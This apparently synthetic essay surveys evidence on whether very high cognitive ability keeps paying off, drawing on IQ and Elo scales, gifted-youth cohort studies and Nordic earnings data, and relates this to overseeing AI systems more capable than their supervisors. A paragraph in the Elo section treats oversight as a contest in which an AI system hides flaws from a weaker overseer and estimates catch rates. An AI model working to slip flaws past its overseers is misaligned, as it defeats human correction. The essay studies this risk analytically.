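# Returns to Very High Cognitive Ability, and the Supervision of AI Systems More Capable Than Their Overseers

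## What it means for ability to keep paying off

Returns to cognitive ability are the improvements in some outcome, such as earnings, discoveries or games won, that result from greater ability in the mind doing the work. Few people doubt that such returns exist across the ordinary human range. People disagree about whether a mind far above the best human minds would keep gaining from its extra ability, or whether intelligence mostly stops mattering at some level that clever people have already reached. Psychologists have followed gifted children for decades partly to find out. AI systems have since made the question a practical one.

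The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think trained people already forecast elections about as well as anyone can, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better. The economics writer Noah Smith quotes them in his newsletter, Noahpinion, alongside François Chollet, an AI researcher who builds tests of machine ability and holds a more general version of this view. Chollet thinks intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, and he compares raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Once the ball is nearly a sphere, more polishing does little. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives a reason to expect similar diminishing returns outside mathematics and games: accurate predictions need reliable information, and the amount available is limited.

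The opposite expectation goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Why do people think humans are stupid*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes an evolutionary case for the same expectation. People built civilisations almost as soon as the smartest of them could, which suggests that humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to do so. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least once many AI systems work together. They describe superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who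 spend ten years on a single problem, but they say it would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Both camps therefore expect limits, and they disagree about how far above human intelligence the useful gains run out.

Whether greater ability keeps improving results matters to anyone who has to supervise a more capable system. An overseer is the person, group or AI system that checks and corrects another system's work, and the capability gap is the difference in ability between the overseer and the system it supervises. If greater ability stops improving results just above the level of the best human experts, a system could beat its overseer on every test and still produce work only slightly better than the overseer's own. If results keep improving, the same gap in test scores could mean that the system's work contains errors or plans that no human reviewer would recognise.

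People are already basing policy proposals on guesses about how much greater ability helps. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping control of AI requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026 by company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) advises against making such limits the priority, on the grounds that returns to ability nearly vanish at the highest levels.

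None of these positions follows merely from the fact that greater ability improves results. The gains could still level off at some point. Even if they never did, oversight could remain possible, since a weak chess player can confirm that a grandmaster's move gives checkmate. A plateau would not make supervision easy either, because a system no smarter than its overseer might still work a thousand times faster or run in a million copies.

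### General ability and the IQ scale

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, such as vocabulary and the mental rotation of shapes. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and attributed it to a common factor, now written as *g*. General ability, in this sense, is what performance on many different mental tasks has in common. Statisticians estimate it with factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of underlying quantities that would account for the correlations among the tests. In a varied set of tests, the common factor typically accounts for a little under half of the differences in people's scores, and narrower skills and measurement error account for the rest. Researchers do something similar for AI systems by pooling scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

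IQ tests express cognitive ability as a single number. A child who takes one may receive a score for each of five groups of abilities and then an overall score, the Full Scale IQ, according to OpenStax's psychology textbook *Measures of Intelligence*. To set the scores, the publisher gives the test to a large sample, ranks each raw result among people of the same age, and assigns the score that holds the same rank on a bell curve with an average of 100. Most publishers set the curve's standard deviation (SD), the usual measure of spread, at 15 points.

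The curve determines how rare each score is. About 1 person in 44 scores above 130, two standard deviations above the average. About 1 in 740 scores above 145, and about 1 in 31,600 above 160. A publisher that tests 2,200 people should therefore expect three of them above 145 and probably nobody above 160, so scores at the very top rest on extrapolation. A score near 195 corresponds to one person in eight billion, and past that point there is nobody left to rank. An AI with an IQ of 10,000, a phrase that Chollet mocks, would have no defined position on the scale.

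The scale also lacks a true zero. *Levels of Measurement*, from a Macmillan statistics textbook, gives speed as an example of a scale that has one. A car going 20 miles per hour is twice as fast as one going 10 because zero means the car is standing still. An IQ of zero marks a rank so low that no one holds it, not an absence of intelligence. "Twice as intelligent" therefore has no fixed meaning. Even RIOT IQ, a test vendor, tells its customers in *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025) that a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as smart as a person with an IQ of 70.

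The same vendor does claim that IQ points are equal units, so that the step from 80 to 90 is the same increase in intelligence as the step from 110 to 120. This is disputed, and there is reason to doubt it, because publishers space the scores by how rare each performance is, which doesn't guarantee that the steps are equal in any other respect.

### The shape of the returns

The table below uses invented numbers to show how many problems researchers might each solve in a decade if they differed only in ability.

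| Ability score | Linear | Flattening | Plateau | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 115 | 20 | 26 | 20 | 20 |
| 130 | 30 | 36 | 30 | 40 |
| 145 | 40 | 42 | 30 | 80 |
| 160 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 160 |

With linear returns, each additional 15 points leads to ten more solved problems. With flattening returns, each step still helps, but less than the one before. A plateau is a level, here 130, above which more ability no longer improves the outcome. With accelerating returns, the largest gains come at the top, and the researcher at 160 solves more problems than the other four combined.

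Most of these shapes depend on how someone chose to number the axes. If we count doublings instead of problems in the last column, the accelerating curve becomes a straight line, with one doubling for every 15 points. Renumbering the ability axis can also straighten the curve. A publisher could relabel the scores 130, 145 and 160 as 145, 205 and 325 without changing anyone's rank, and the last column would then form a straight line even when counted in problems.

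The same difficulty applies to machines. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems by intelligence, it would remain unclear what numbers to give them, and the same progress could show increasing returns on one natural scale and diminishing returns on another. One of his examples concerns reliability. Suppose a system improves from 90 percent of answers right to 99 percent and then to 99.9. Measured by accuracy, the second improvement is a tenth the size of the first. Measured by the average number of tasks between failures, each improvement is tenfold, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The last step hardly matters for film recommendations, but it may decide whether a driverless car is usable.

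Whether returns to ability diminish depends on how ability and outcomes are measured, so the claim has no definite meaning until both scales are specified. A plateau, where ability stops mattering above some level, stays flat under any rescaling that preserves order. But a plateau is hard to establish in practice, because very few people are at the top of the range and a shallow slope among them is hard to distinguish from a flat one.

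Returns to ability also depend on the task. A person who already solves nearly every easy problem has little to gain on them from extra ability, but quite possibly a lot to gain on hard ones. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, another LessWrong essay, considers a task at which most very smart people would succeed less than one time in twenty. Its rough estimate is that succeeding more than half the time might take something like 30 more IQ points, and that the advantage would be huge. There are still harder tasks, with no obvious limit. Returns can therefore flatten on every single task but keep climbing overall, as long as there are harder tasks that somebody wants done.

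### Doing better and winning

Suppose two laboratories are racing to develop the same drug, and one finishes in 1,000 days and the other in 1,001. Patients get the drug one day sooner than they would have without the faster laboratory, but that laboratory gets a twenty-year patent and the slower one gets nothing.

The patients' extra day is an absolute return, which depends on how good the work is, while the patent is a competitive return, which depends on who wins. A small difference in ability can barely change the first and still decide the second. The laboratories' work is practically equal in quality, so an observer who looked only at quality would conclude that extra ability had stopped improving results, while one who looked only at the patent would conclude that a slight advantage in ability was worth a fortune.

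Luck weakens this effect. If chance delays can shift either laboratory's finishing date by months, the abler one wins only slightly more than half of such races. But repetition restores the advantage. A player who wins 51 percent of single rounds will win about 98 percent of matches that run to 10,001 rounds, and many real contests, such as those in trading, consist of very many small rounds.

Much of the argument about superintelligence depends on whether people mean absolute or relative returns to ability. Chollet's ball analogy is about absolute returns, and even if it is correct, a slight advantage in ability could still win every prize. Genewein and colleagues expect most of the cognitive work that machines do today to become a cheap commodity, except in adversarial situations such as cyber-defence, where only the strongest models may be good enough. Ord worries that if AI systems improve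 their successors, the leader would pull further ahead of a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

### Elo ratings and the capability gap

Competitive ability has a better scale than IQ. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physics professor and chess master, devised it for chess, and AI researchers now apply it to game-playing programs. An Elo rating is a score from head-to-head results in which the difference between two players gives the expected share of wins:

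p = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent − own)/400))

Here p is the player's expected score per game, "own" is the player's rating, and a draw counts as half a win. Equal players expect 50 percent. A player 100 points stronger than the opponent expects 64 percent, one 200 points stronger 76 percent, and one 400 points stronger 91 percent. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figures for gaps of 100 and 200 points but 92 percent for 400. It differs slightly because the federation works from the normal curve, as an earlier handbook, FIDE (2003), sets out. An expected score of 64 percent could mean 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses in 100 games, rather than 64 wins.

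Under the Elo formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 means a hundred to one. A given gap in Elo therefore means the same odds anywhere on the scale, whereas no one can say with confidence that equal gaps in IQ are equivalent. But Elo has no true zero, because adding 500 points to every rating would change no prediction, and FIDE calls the scale "arbitrary" in its regulations. As Ord notes, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so progress in chess programs that looks roughly linear in Elo is exponential in strength.

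Elo also measures only relative skill, so if every chess player improved by the same amount, the ratings would not change. Nor can it measure the gap between two players when one wins every game. Under FIDE's rules, a perfect score corresponds to no determinate rating difference, so the federation uses 800 points by convention. Chess engines now beat human champions so regularly that these games reveal little about the size of the engines' lead, and their makers rate them against one another instead. Similarly, an overseer that always lost to an AI system could not tell from the results how much more capable the system was.

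A capability gap can be expressed in Elo points by treating supervision as a contest in which a system tries to slip a flaw past its overseer and the overseer tries to catch it. An overseer rated 400 points below the system would catch about one flaw in eleven. That figure assumes that the system is working against its overseer, and many systems may not be. It also assumes that the 400 points measure skill at hiding and finding flaws, but the gap in another skill may be a different size. An overseer 400 points weaker at writing programs might be only 50 points weaker at finding flaws in them, and would then catch about 43 percent of the flaws.

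## Whether the ablest people achieve more than the merely able

In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that a higher IQ helps people succeed only up to about 120. Psychologists call this the "good enough" or threshold hypothesis. About one person in eleven scores above 120, so the benefit would level off among ordinary university students, far below the level people would call genius.

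Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, quote similar claims from other popular books. The columnist David Brooks wrote in 2011 that an IQ of 150 brings little measurable benefit over a lifetime compared with an IQ of 120. Anders Ericsson and Robert Pool wrote in 2016 that IQ and productivity do not correlate among professional scientists. Academic supporters of a threshold disagree about where it lies. The psychologist Russell Warne (2025), in *Is Very High Intelligence More Beneficial than Moderately High Intelligence?*, lists one who put it at 120 in 1976 and another who put it at 150 in 1984. Warne, who works for the test vendor RIOT IQ, rejects all of these thresholds.

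The idea that ability stops mattering above a certain level draws part of its appeal from a study that the Stanford psychologist Lewis Terman began in 1921. Terman followed about 1,500 Californian children, most of them with IQs of 135 or more. Many did well, but none won a Nobel Prize, while two children his team had tested and turned down, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about eight times as many people score between 120 and 135 as score above 135. Even if each person in the higher group were four times as likely to win a Nobel Prize, about two-thirds of the winners from the two groups would come from the lower one.

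Creativity researchers have also looked for IQ thresholds. *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) describes a 2013 study by Jauk and colleagues in which the number of ideas people came up with stopped rising with IQ at about 85, and the originality of those ideas at about 100. But Jauk and colleagues found no threshold for creative achievement, which is closer to what Gladwell was writing about.

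The good-enough hypothesis holds that above some threshold, greater ability does not lead to greater achievement, so testing it requires comparing people who are all above that threshold. If the abler among them still achieve more, achievement does not level off where the hypothesis's supporters say it does. Showing that gifted children outperform average ones is not enough, because that would be expected even if the hypothesis were true. Lubinski and Benbow (2021), in *Intellectual Precocity*, think a fair comparison needs a test hard enough to distinguish among its top scorers, a large sample, achievements that most people of high ability do not reach, and enough years for careers to develop. They think the hypothesis has survived because earlier research failed to meet these conditions.

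### How a narrow sample hides a slope

Ericsson and Pool's claim about scientists could be true even if extra ability helps scientists a great deal, because a correlation weakens when researchers study only a narrow slice of the population, an effect called range restriction.

If an outcome has a correlation of 0.5 with ability in the whole population, it rises on average by 0.5 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability. Ability accounts for 25 percent of the variance in the outcome (the square of 0.5), and effort, luck and everything else account for the other 75 percent.

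Now keep only the top 1 percent in ability. These people differ much less in ability than the population does, with a standard deviation only 0.31 times as large. In everything else they vary as much as before. The correlation among them is

r = (0.5 × 0.31) / √(0.75 + 0.5² × 0.31²) ≈ 0.18

The share of differences in outcomes that ability explains is the spread due to ability divided by the total spread. That share is now only about 3 percent, but the slope relating outcomes to ability has not changed. Someone with an IQ of 155 can still expect to do half a standard deviation better than someone with an IQ of 140, the same gain as from 100 to 115.

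A researcher who tested 50 people from this group would find a statistically significant correlation only about one time in four. Samples this small are common in research on experts. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reviewed studies of music, sports and chess and found the evidence hard to interpret, partly for this reason.

Easy tests make the problem worse. More than 2,000 American pupils in the class of 2018 earned a perfect score on the SAT, the main college entrance exam. These pupils did not all have the same ability, as Kell and Wai point out, but the exam was too easy to tell them apart. Within this group, SAT scores don't vary, so they cannot correlate with later achievement or anything else.

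Studying people who have already succeeded creates a separate problem. Height helps in basketball, but among professional players it hardly correlates with performance, and the correlation is sometimes negative. This is because short players reach the professional leagues only if they are exceptionally skilled. Similarly, a scientist with a modest IQ who wins a university post probably has other unusual strengths. This selection can flatten the slope itself, so established scientists are a poor group in which to look for a threshold.

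Gladwell's readers could still fairly conclude that IQ is a poor guide to which of two gifted children will do better, since 3 percent is not much. Psychologists can also rely too heavily on range restriction. They often adjust a correlation upward to estimate its value in the full population. HumRRO, an American research organisation, credits the psychologist Paul Sackett with showing that statistical corrections had led the field to overrate cognitive ability as a predictor of job performance.

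### Tests across the whole range

Sackett had earlier helped run one of the largest tests of the good-enough hypothesis. *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings* (Arneson, Sackett and Beatty, 2011) compared test scores with later performance in four data sets. These covered 170,286 people, according to the blog post *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011). More than 150,000 of them were students who entered 110 American colleges in 2006, and whose performance was measured by first-year grades. About 5,000 were soldiers whose job performance the US Army had rated. The other two data sets followed school pupils into college.

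The researchers first checked that scores did not bunch at the top. They then drew a smoothed curve through each data set, without assuming its shape in advance. They also fitted an equation containing both ability and its square, in which the coefficient on the squared term is negative if returns flatten. They repeated this test on people more than one standard deviation above average. Finally, they divided the ability range into four bands and compared the slopes.

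In all four data sets, performance rose with ability across the whole range, and the slope was often steeper at the top than at the bottom. The steeper slope may only reflect the scales used for grades and job ratings, but the finding that performance never levelled off does not depend on those scales. Sackett told the Association for Psychological Science that a college could reasonably prefer an applicant at the 99th percentile to one at the 98th.

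This is good evidence against a threshold at 120, but weaker evidence about higher scores. The top band started one standard deviation above average, which in the general population is an IQ of 115, and six in seven people above that score below 130. College students are an abler group, so their top band extended to higher IQs. But first-year grades are a modest achievement, and students who earn good ones can still have unremarkable careers.

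Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, examined a wider range of life outcomes. They used four studies, with 48,558 participants in total, that had followed representative groups of Americans and Britons since as early as 1957. For each outcome they calculated R², the share of the differences between people that ability measured in youth could predict. Average R² ranged from 0.002, which is practically nothing, to 0.256, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Allowing for a curved relationship raised R² by only 0.001 on average. They found no threshold above which higher scores stopped helping and no harm from high ability, although a Swedish study later reported a plateau for earnings.

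The average R² improvement of 0.001 that Brown and colleagues found is evidence against Gladwell's threshold of 120, at least for outcomes that depend strongly on ability, but it doesn't rule out a complete plateau at 130. Suppose an outcome rises by half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of ability, then stops rising at IQ 130. Because so few people score above 130, a line that bends there would raise R² by only about 0.001 over a straight one across the whole population. If the bend came at 120, the improvement would be about 0.006.

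### The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth

To study achievement above an IQ of 130, researchers need many people from the top 1 percent and a test that can separate them. The psychologist Julian Stanley got both by giving the SAT to children of 12 and 13 in the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which he began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Most Americans take the test between 16 and 18, when nearly all of Stanley's recruits would have scored close to the maximum. At 12, their scores varied widely. They had not yet studied much of the material, so they had to reason their way to the answers.

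The first three groups were selected using increasingly high cutoffs. Children tested between 1972 and 1974 had to score in the top 1 percent for their age in mathematics or verbal reasoning, which corresponds to a general IQ of about 135. The cutoff was the top 0.5 percent for the group tested between 1976 and 1979, and the top 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000, for the group tested between 1980 and 1983.

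Park (2007), in *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences*, traced 2,409 people from these groups at least 25 years after their tests. Those who stopped at a bachelor's or master's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics had averaged 575 on the mathematics section as children, while those who earned a PhD in these fields had averaged 642. Those who reached tenure-track posts in these fields had averaged 659 if their university was outside the American top 50 and 697 if it was inside. The last group had only 18 people, but its lowest scorer had outscored more than 60 percent of an entirely gifted sample.

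Kell and Lubinski (2014), in *The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity*, start from ability rather than from achievements, as Park's averages do. They sorted 2,329 participants into quarters by their combined SAT score as children and compared the top quarter with the bottom one more than 25 years later. The odds of an income in the top 5 percent were 2.31 times as high in the top quarter. The odds ratio was 3.01 for patents, 3.56 for doctorates, and between 4.5 and 5 for literary and scientific publications. If the good-enough hypothesis were correct, all of these ratios should have been close to 1.

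Warne's article describes these odds ratios as how many times "more likely" each achievement was, but an odds ratio above 1 overstates that. If 10 percent of the bottom quarter held doctorates, their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3.56 gives a rate of 28 percent in the top quarter, about 2.8 times the bottom quarter's rate. The two measures are closer for rarer achievements.

The quarters also cover a wider span of ability than the phrase "top 1 percent" suggests. In the general population, the top quarter of the top 1 percent starts at an IQ of about 142, and hardly anyone in it has ability found in only 1 in 10,000 people. Stanley's project sought out children at that level, and they make up more than a tenth of the three groups combined. The study is therefore closer to comparing the very able with the extraordinarily able. That makes it a good test for a plateau, but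 it exaggerates how much differences in ability matter among typical members of the top 1 percent.

The SAT also measured more than general ability in these children. Robertson, Smeets and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond the Threshold Hypothesis*, conclude that the level of ability predicts how much people achieve, while the balance of mathematical, verbal and spatial ability predicts the field they achieve it in. Park found the same pattern in future scientists and future writers. A single IQ score would miss some of this, so a study that used one might find a weaker relationship with achievement.

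### One in ten thousand

Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed 320 members of the third group to the age of 38. Information on degrees came from a survey, and information on jobs, patents and publications came from a later internet search. Doctorates were held by 142 members (44 percent), compared with about 2 percent of Americans, and patents by 49 (15 percent), compared with about 1 percent.

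A separate talent search at Duke University had identified another 259 children at the same level. Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) followed them to age 40 in *When Lightning Strikes Twice*. The table compares both groups with the less select groups from Stanley's study, using figures compiled by Kell and Wai and by Lubinski and Benbow.

| | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 200 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in 10,000 (Duke) |
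|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age at last count | 53 | 48 | 38 | 40 |
| Doctorate | 24% | 31% | 44% | 37% |
| Refereed publication | 21% | 32% | 24% | 39% |
| Patent | 5% | 13% | 15% | 9% |
| National Science Foundation grant | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| National Institutes of Health grant | 3% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Doctorates show the clearest rise with ability. They are also the fairest comparison in the table, since the three groups from Stanley's study reported theirs at about the same age, 33 or 34. The other rows show a less clear pattern. The two groups at 1 in 10,000 had equal ability, but 39 percent of one and 24 percent of the other had published a refereed paper, a bigger difference than any between the ability levels in Stanley's study. Patents were less common in the Duke group than in the 1 in 200 group.

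Those rows offer some support for a plateau near IQ 140, but the rarest groups were about ten years younger when researchers counted their achievements, and patents and publications accumulate with age. Tenure at a major research university also takes years, and the results are similarly mixed. In the third group, 7.5 percent had it by 38, as did 4.3 percent of the Duke group by 40. Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females*, found a rate of 4.1 percent in the first two groups combined after four decades.

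The third group was also 79 percent male, compared with 65 percent for Park's sample. In Park's sample, 10.6 percent of the men held patents but only 1.3 percent of the women. The higher share of men would add only about one percentage point to the patent rate, so it explains little of the gap between 5 and 15 percent.

In *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades*, Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues compared 586 graduate students from leading American programmes in mathematics, engineering and physical science with 380 people who had scored in the top 0.01 percent on a test taken before the age of 13. By their mid-30s the two groups were about equally successful. This is impressive for a test taken so early, but it doesn't settle whether there is a threshold above which more ability stops helping. Admissions committees had chosen the students for their ability but also for their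 interests and track record, which could make up for lower scores.

### Encouragement and credentials

Stanley also helped the children he studied. According to Nature (2016), he wanted to nurture their intellect and improve their chances of changing the world. Lubinski and Benbow conclude that enough extra teaching makes outstanding careers more likely, so this help probably explains some of the difference between the children's later achievements and those of the general population.

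That does not explain why the top quarter did better than the bottom quarter, unless the higher scorers got more help or gained more confidence from their results, both of which are plausible. A child who learns at 12 that only one in 10,000 can match her score may well aim higher than one who learns that she is in the top 1 percent.

The best check on this comes from people who were not recruited through a talent search. Project Talent tested a sample of American high school pupils in 1960 and followed them into adulthood. Wai (2013) examined 1,536 of them alongside 1,975 people from the first groups of Stanley's study, and found that ability in youth mattered for later degrees even within the top 1 percent. Warne reports that the top quarter earned doctorates at 1.52 times the rate of the bottom quarter. This advantage is real but much smaller than Kell and Lubinski's odds ratio of 3.56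 implies. The wider spread of ability in their sample may explain some of the difference, and so may encouragement.

Wai's other sample overlaps with the ones that Park, Robertson and Kell studied, and several of the same researchers worked on all of these studies. The result therefore has fewer independent confirmations than there are papers. Project Talent and the Duke group add new people, but the Duke group has no members of lower ability for comparison.

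Credentials are another possible explanation, because high scores get people into better universities and doctoral programmes, which might by themselves produce the patents and papers. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, tested this by comparing people with the same level of highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate) in a sample of 1,586 from the top 1 percent. Within each level, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication. Lubinski and Benbow add that the pattern holds after allowing for the calibre of the university.

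So credentials cannot be the whole explanation. Comparing people with equal degrees may hide some of the benefit of ability, since ability helps people earn those degrees. Early confidence is harder to rule out, because it would persist whatever degree a person later earned.

### Where extra ability changes little

Some outcomes, such as life satisfaction, have little to do with cognitive ability at any level. Erceg and colleagues found that the correlation between IQ and life satisfaction was close to zero (between −0.09 and 0.01) among participants with IQs below 92, from 92 to 108, and above 108. A lack of correlation above 120 is not evidence of a threshold if there is also no correlation at lower IQs. There is also no good evidence that very high ability makes people unhappy. Warne cites a study in which children with IQs above 144 had no more social or emotional problems than children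 with IQs between 110 and 120.

One outcome in Erceg and colleagues' study did roughly fit the good-enough hypothesis. People's ratings of themselves as employees correlated with IQ at 0.46 in the lowest IQ band and at about 0.05 in the other two. But the relationship levelled off near an IQ of 92, far below Gladwell's figure, and people don't judge their own work impartially.

The evidence extends only to an IQ of about 160, because even SAT scores at age 12 are a poor way to rank the few people above that level. The 21 people in the 1-in-10,000 group who later took advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of a possible 800 in mathematics. Kell and colleagues could show that the 1-in-10,000 group achieved more than the top 1 percent as a whole, but they had little means of telling whether its ablest members achieved more than the rest. Any conclusion about minds beyond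 the human range has to rest on other evidence.

Even in this group, most people did nothing that would make them famous. More than half had no doctorate, 85 percent had no patent, and two of the 320 had published novels. This is compatible with rising returns to ability, because a rate can triple and still be low. The achievements were also very uneven. One person accounted for 500 of the group's 872 musical productions, and seven people had received 77 percent of its grant money. Everyone in the group had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 as children, so the differences between those few and the others came mostly from something the test had not measured.

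## Why the highest earners and leaders are not the ablest people

The people who run large companies or earn the most are mostly fairly able rather than exceptionally able, although greater ability goes with greater achievement even among gifted children. About one Swedish man in six scores higher on a cognitive test than the typical chief executive of a large Swedish company, and Sweden's best-paid 1 percent score slightly below the people who earn somewhat less.

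The modest average ability of leaders does not mean that extra ability did nothing for those who had it. This weakens an argument that sceptics about powerful AI sometimes make. They reason that if processing a lot of information quickly were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of test scores. Because leaders don't, the sceptics expect a far more intelligent machine to gain less power than people fear.

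### The Swedish plateau

For decades Sweden conscripted its young men and gave them a cognitive test at 18 or 19. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, matched those scores to later wages in the national registers, which include the very high incomes that surveys usually miss. They began with 670,203 men who entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003, and kept the 59,387 Swedish-born men who had taken the compulsory test and whose wages they could follow for 11 years around the age of 40 (quoted in a blog post, Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals*, 2023).

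Across most of the wage range, better-paid men had higher scores. Above about €60,000 a year, average ability levelled off at roughly one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just beneath them, although they earned twice as much as the top 2 to 3 percent, according to Linköping University's summary of the study. Job prestige followed a similar but weaker pattern. Differences in prestige among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their test scores.

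The small dip at the very top could be due to chance. The top 1 percent contains only about 590 men, so sampling error could move their average by up to 0.08 standard deviations either way. The plateau covers roughly the top tenth of earners, about 6,000 men, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

Keuschnigg and his co-authors concluded that men with extraordinary wages were no more deserving, at least in cognitive ability, than men who earned half as much. They attribute the highest wages to family resources and lucky early breaks that compound over a career. The University of Amsterdam (2023) cautions that the study covered only men in Sweden and only their cognitive skills.

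### Income by ability, and ability by income

The Swedish plateau describes how ability changes with income, so it does not show that extra ability stops improving results. It is useful to someone who meets a millionaire and wonders how clever she is. An employer deciding whether to pay extra for a brilliant applicant needs to know how results change with ability.

Suppose income depends on ability and on everything else ("luck"), that ability and luck both follow bell curves, and that ability and income have a correlation of 0.4. Average income then rises by 0.4 standard deviations for each standard deviation of ability, and average ability rises by the same amount for each standard deviation of income. People whose income is one standard deviation above the mean have an average ability 0.40 standard deviations above the mean. At the 99th percentile of income, 2.33 standard deviations above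 the mean, average ability is +0.93, and at the threshold of the top 0.1 percent it is +1.24.

If ability and income are only moderately correlated, one person in nine would be more able than the typical one-in-a-thousand earner. But average ability would still keep rising with income, so a moderate correlation cannot by itself explain a plateau in ability.

One possible explanation is that more ability eventually stops raising income. Another is that luck has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme luck is much more common than a bell curve allows. The table gives average ability, in standard deviations, at three levels of income. The columns differ only in how luck is distributed. In all of them, the correlation between ability and income is 0.4, and each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to income at every level of ability.

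| Income | Bell-curve luck | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SD above the mean | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 99th percentile | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 99.9th percentile | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

If luck has an exponential tail (here a Laplace distribution), each further step of good luck is rarer than the last by the same factor, and average ability levels off among the highest earners. If luck has a power-law tail (here Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), extreme luck is even more common, and the very highest earners are less able on average than the people below them.

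The plateau follows from a short calculation. Let income be *y* = *a* + *l*, where *a* is ability and *l* is luck, and let the frequency of high luck fall off as e^(−l/s). Among people with a high income *y*, the share with ability *a* is then proportional to

e^(−a²/2) × e^(−(y − a)/s), which is proportional to e^(−(a − 1/s)²/2)

This is a bell curve centred on 1/s. It doesn't depend on *y*, so average ability is the same at every high income. A correlation of 0.4 requires s = 1.62, which makes that average 0.62.

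In this example, higher ability still raises a person's chance of reaching the top 1 percent of incomes. The chance is 0.8 percent for someone of average ability, 1.5 percent at one standard deviation above the mean, 2.8 percent at two and 5.3 percent at three. Each additional standard deviation multiplies it by about 1.85.

In the blog post *IQ & Income*, Persistent Ruminator recognises that the two questions are different but still takes the Swedish plateau as a sign of diminishing returns. The argument is that if an IQ above 115 helped people much, the average among top earners would be above 115. In the exponential example a higher IQ does help, but people three standard deviations above the mean hardly raise the average, because they are only about 1 in 740 of the population and each has a 5 percent chance of success.

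Keuschnigg and his co-authors also write that ability plays "no role in differentiating wages" above the threshold. This could be true even if ability helped men pass the threshold, because the less able men above it needed more luck to get there, and that luck offsets their lower ability. In that case, a higher score would still improve an 18-year-old's prospects.

Sources of heavy-tailed luck include inheritance, family connections, and cumulative advantage, which was behind the Swedish researchers' hypothesis. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu, in which simulated people of varying skill go through repeated trials. When success in one trial doesn't affect the next, average skill rises in a straight line with the number of successes. When each success makes the next much more likely,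 the people with the most successes are less skilled on average than people with somewhat fewer. Highly skilled people still do well, but moderately skilled people are so much more numerous that the lucky ones among them fill most of the top places.

### No plateau in Finland or Norway

Finland and Norway, like Sweden, tested their conscripts, and researchers found no plateau in either country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes a study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö of more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1 percent of earners scored about one standard deviation above median earners, who scored about half a standard deviation above the bottom 1 percent. Average ability rose most steeply among the highest earners, and earnings also rose most steeply at the top of the ability range.

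*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), an early draft, reports that in the Finnish data the average man at the 80th percentile of earnings scored 8 percentiles below the average man at the 90th, who scored 12 percentiles below the average man in the top 1 percent. In that top group, 29 percent had the highest of the nine possible scores. In Sweden, the share with the highest score falls steeply above the 97th percentile of earnings.

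Terviö also examined how men's earnings vary with their ability. Between the 15th and 90th percentiles of ability, average earnings rank rose in almost a straight line, and above that it rose slightly faster. Men in the top 1 percent of ability had wages in the national top 1 percent in 11 percent of the years between ages 35 and 45. That is far more often than most men, but in any given year nearly nine in ten of the ablest men were not among the highest earners.

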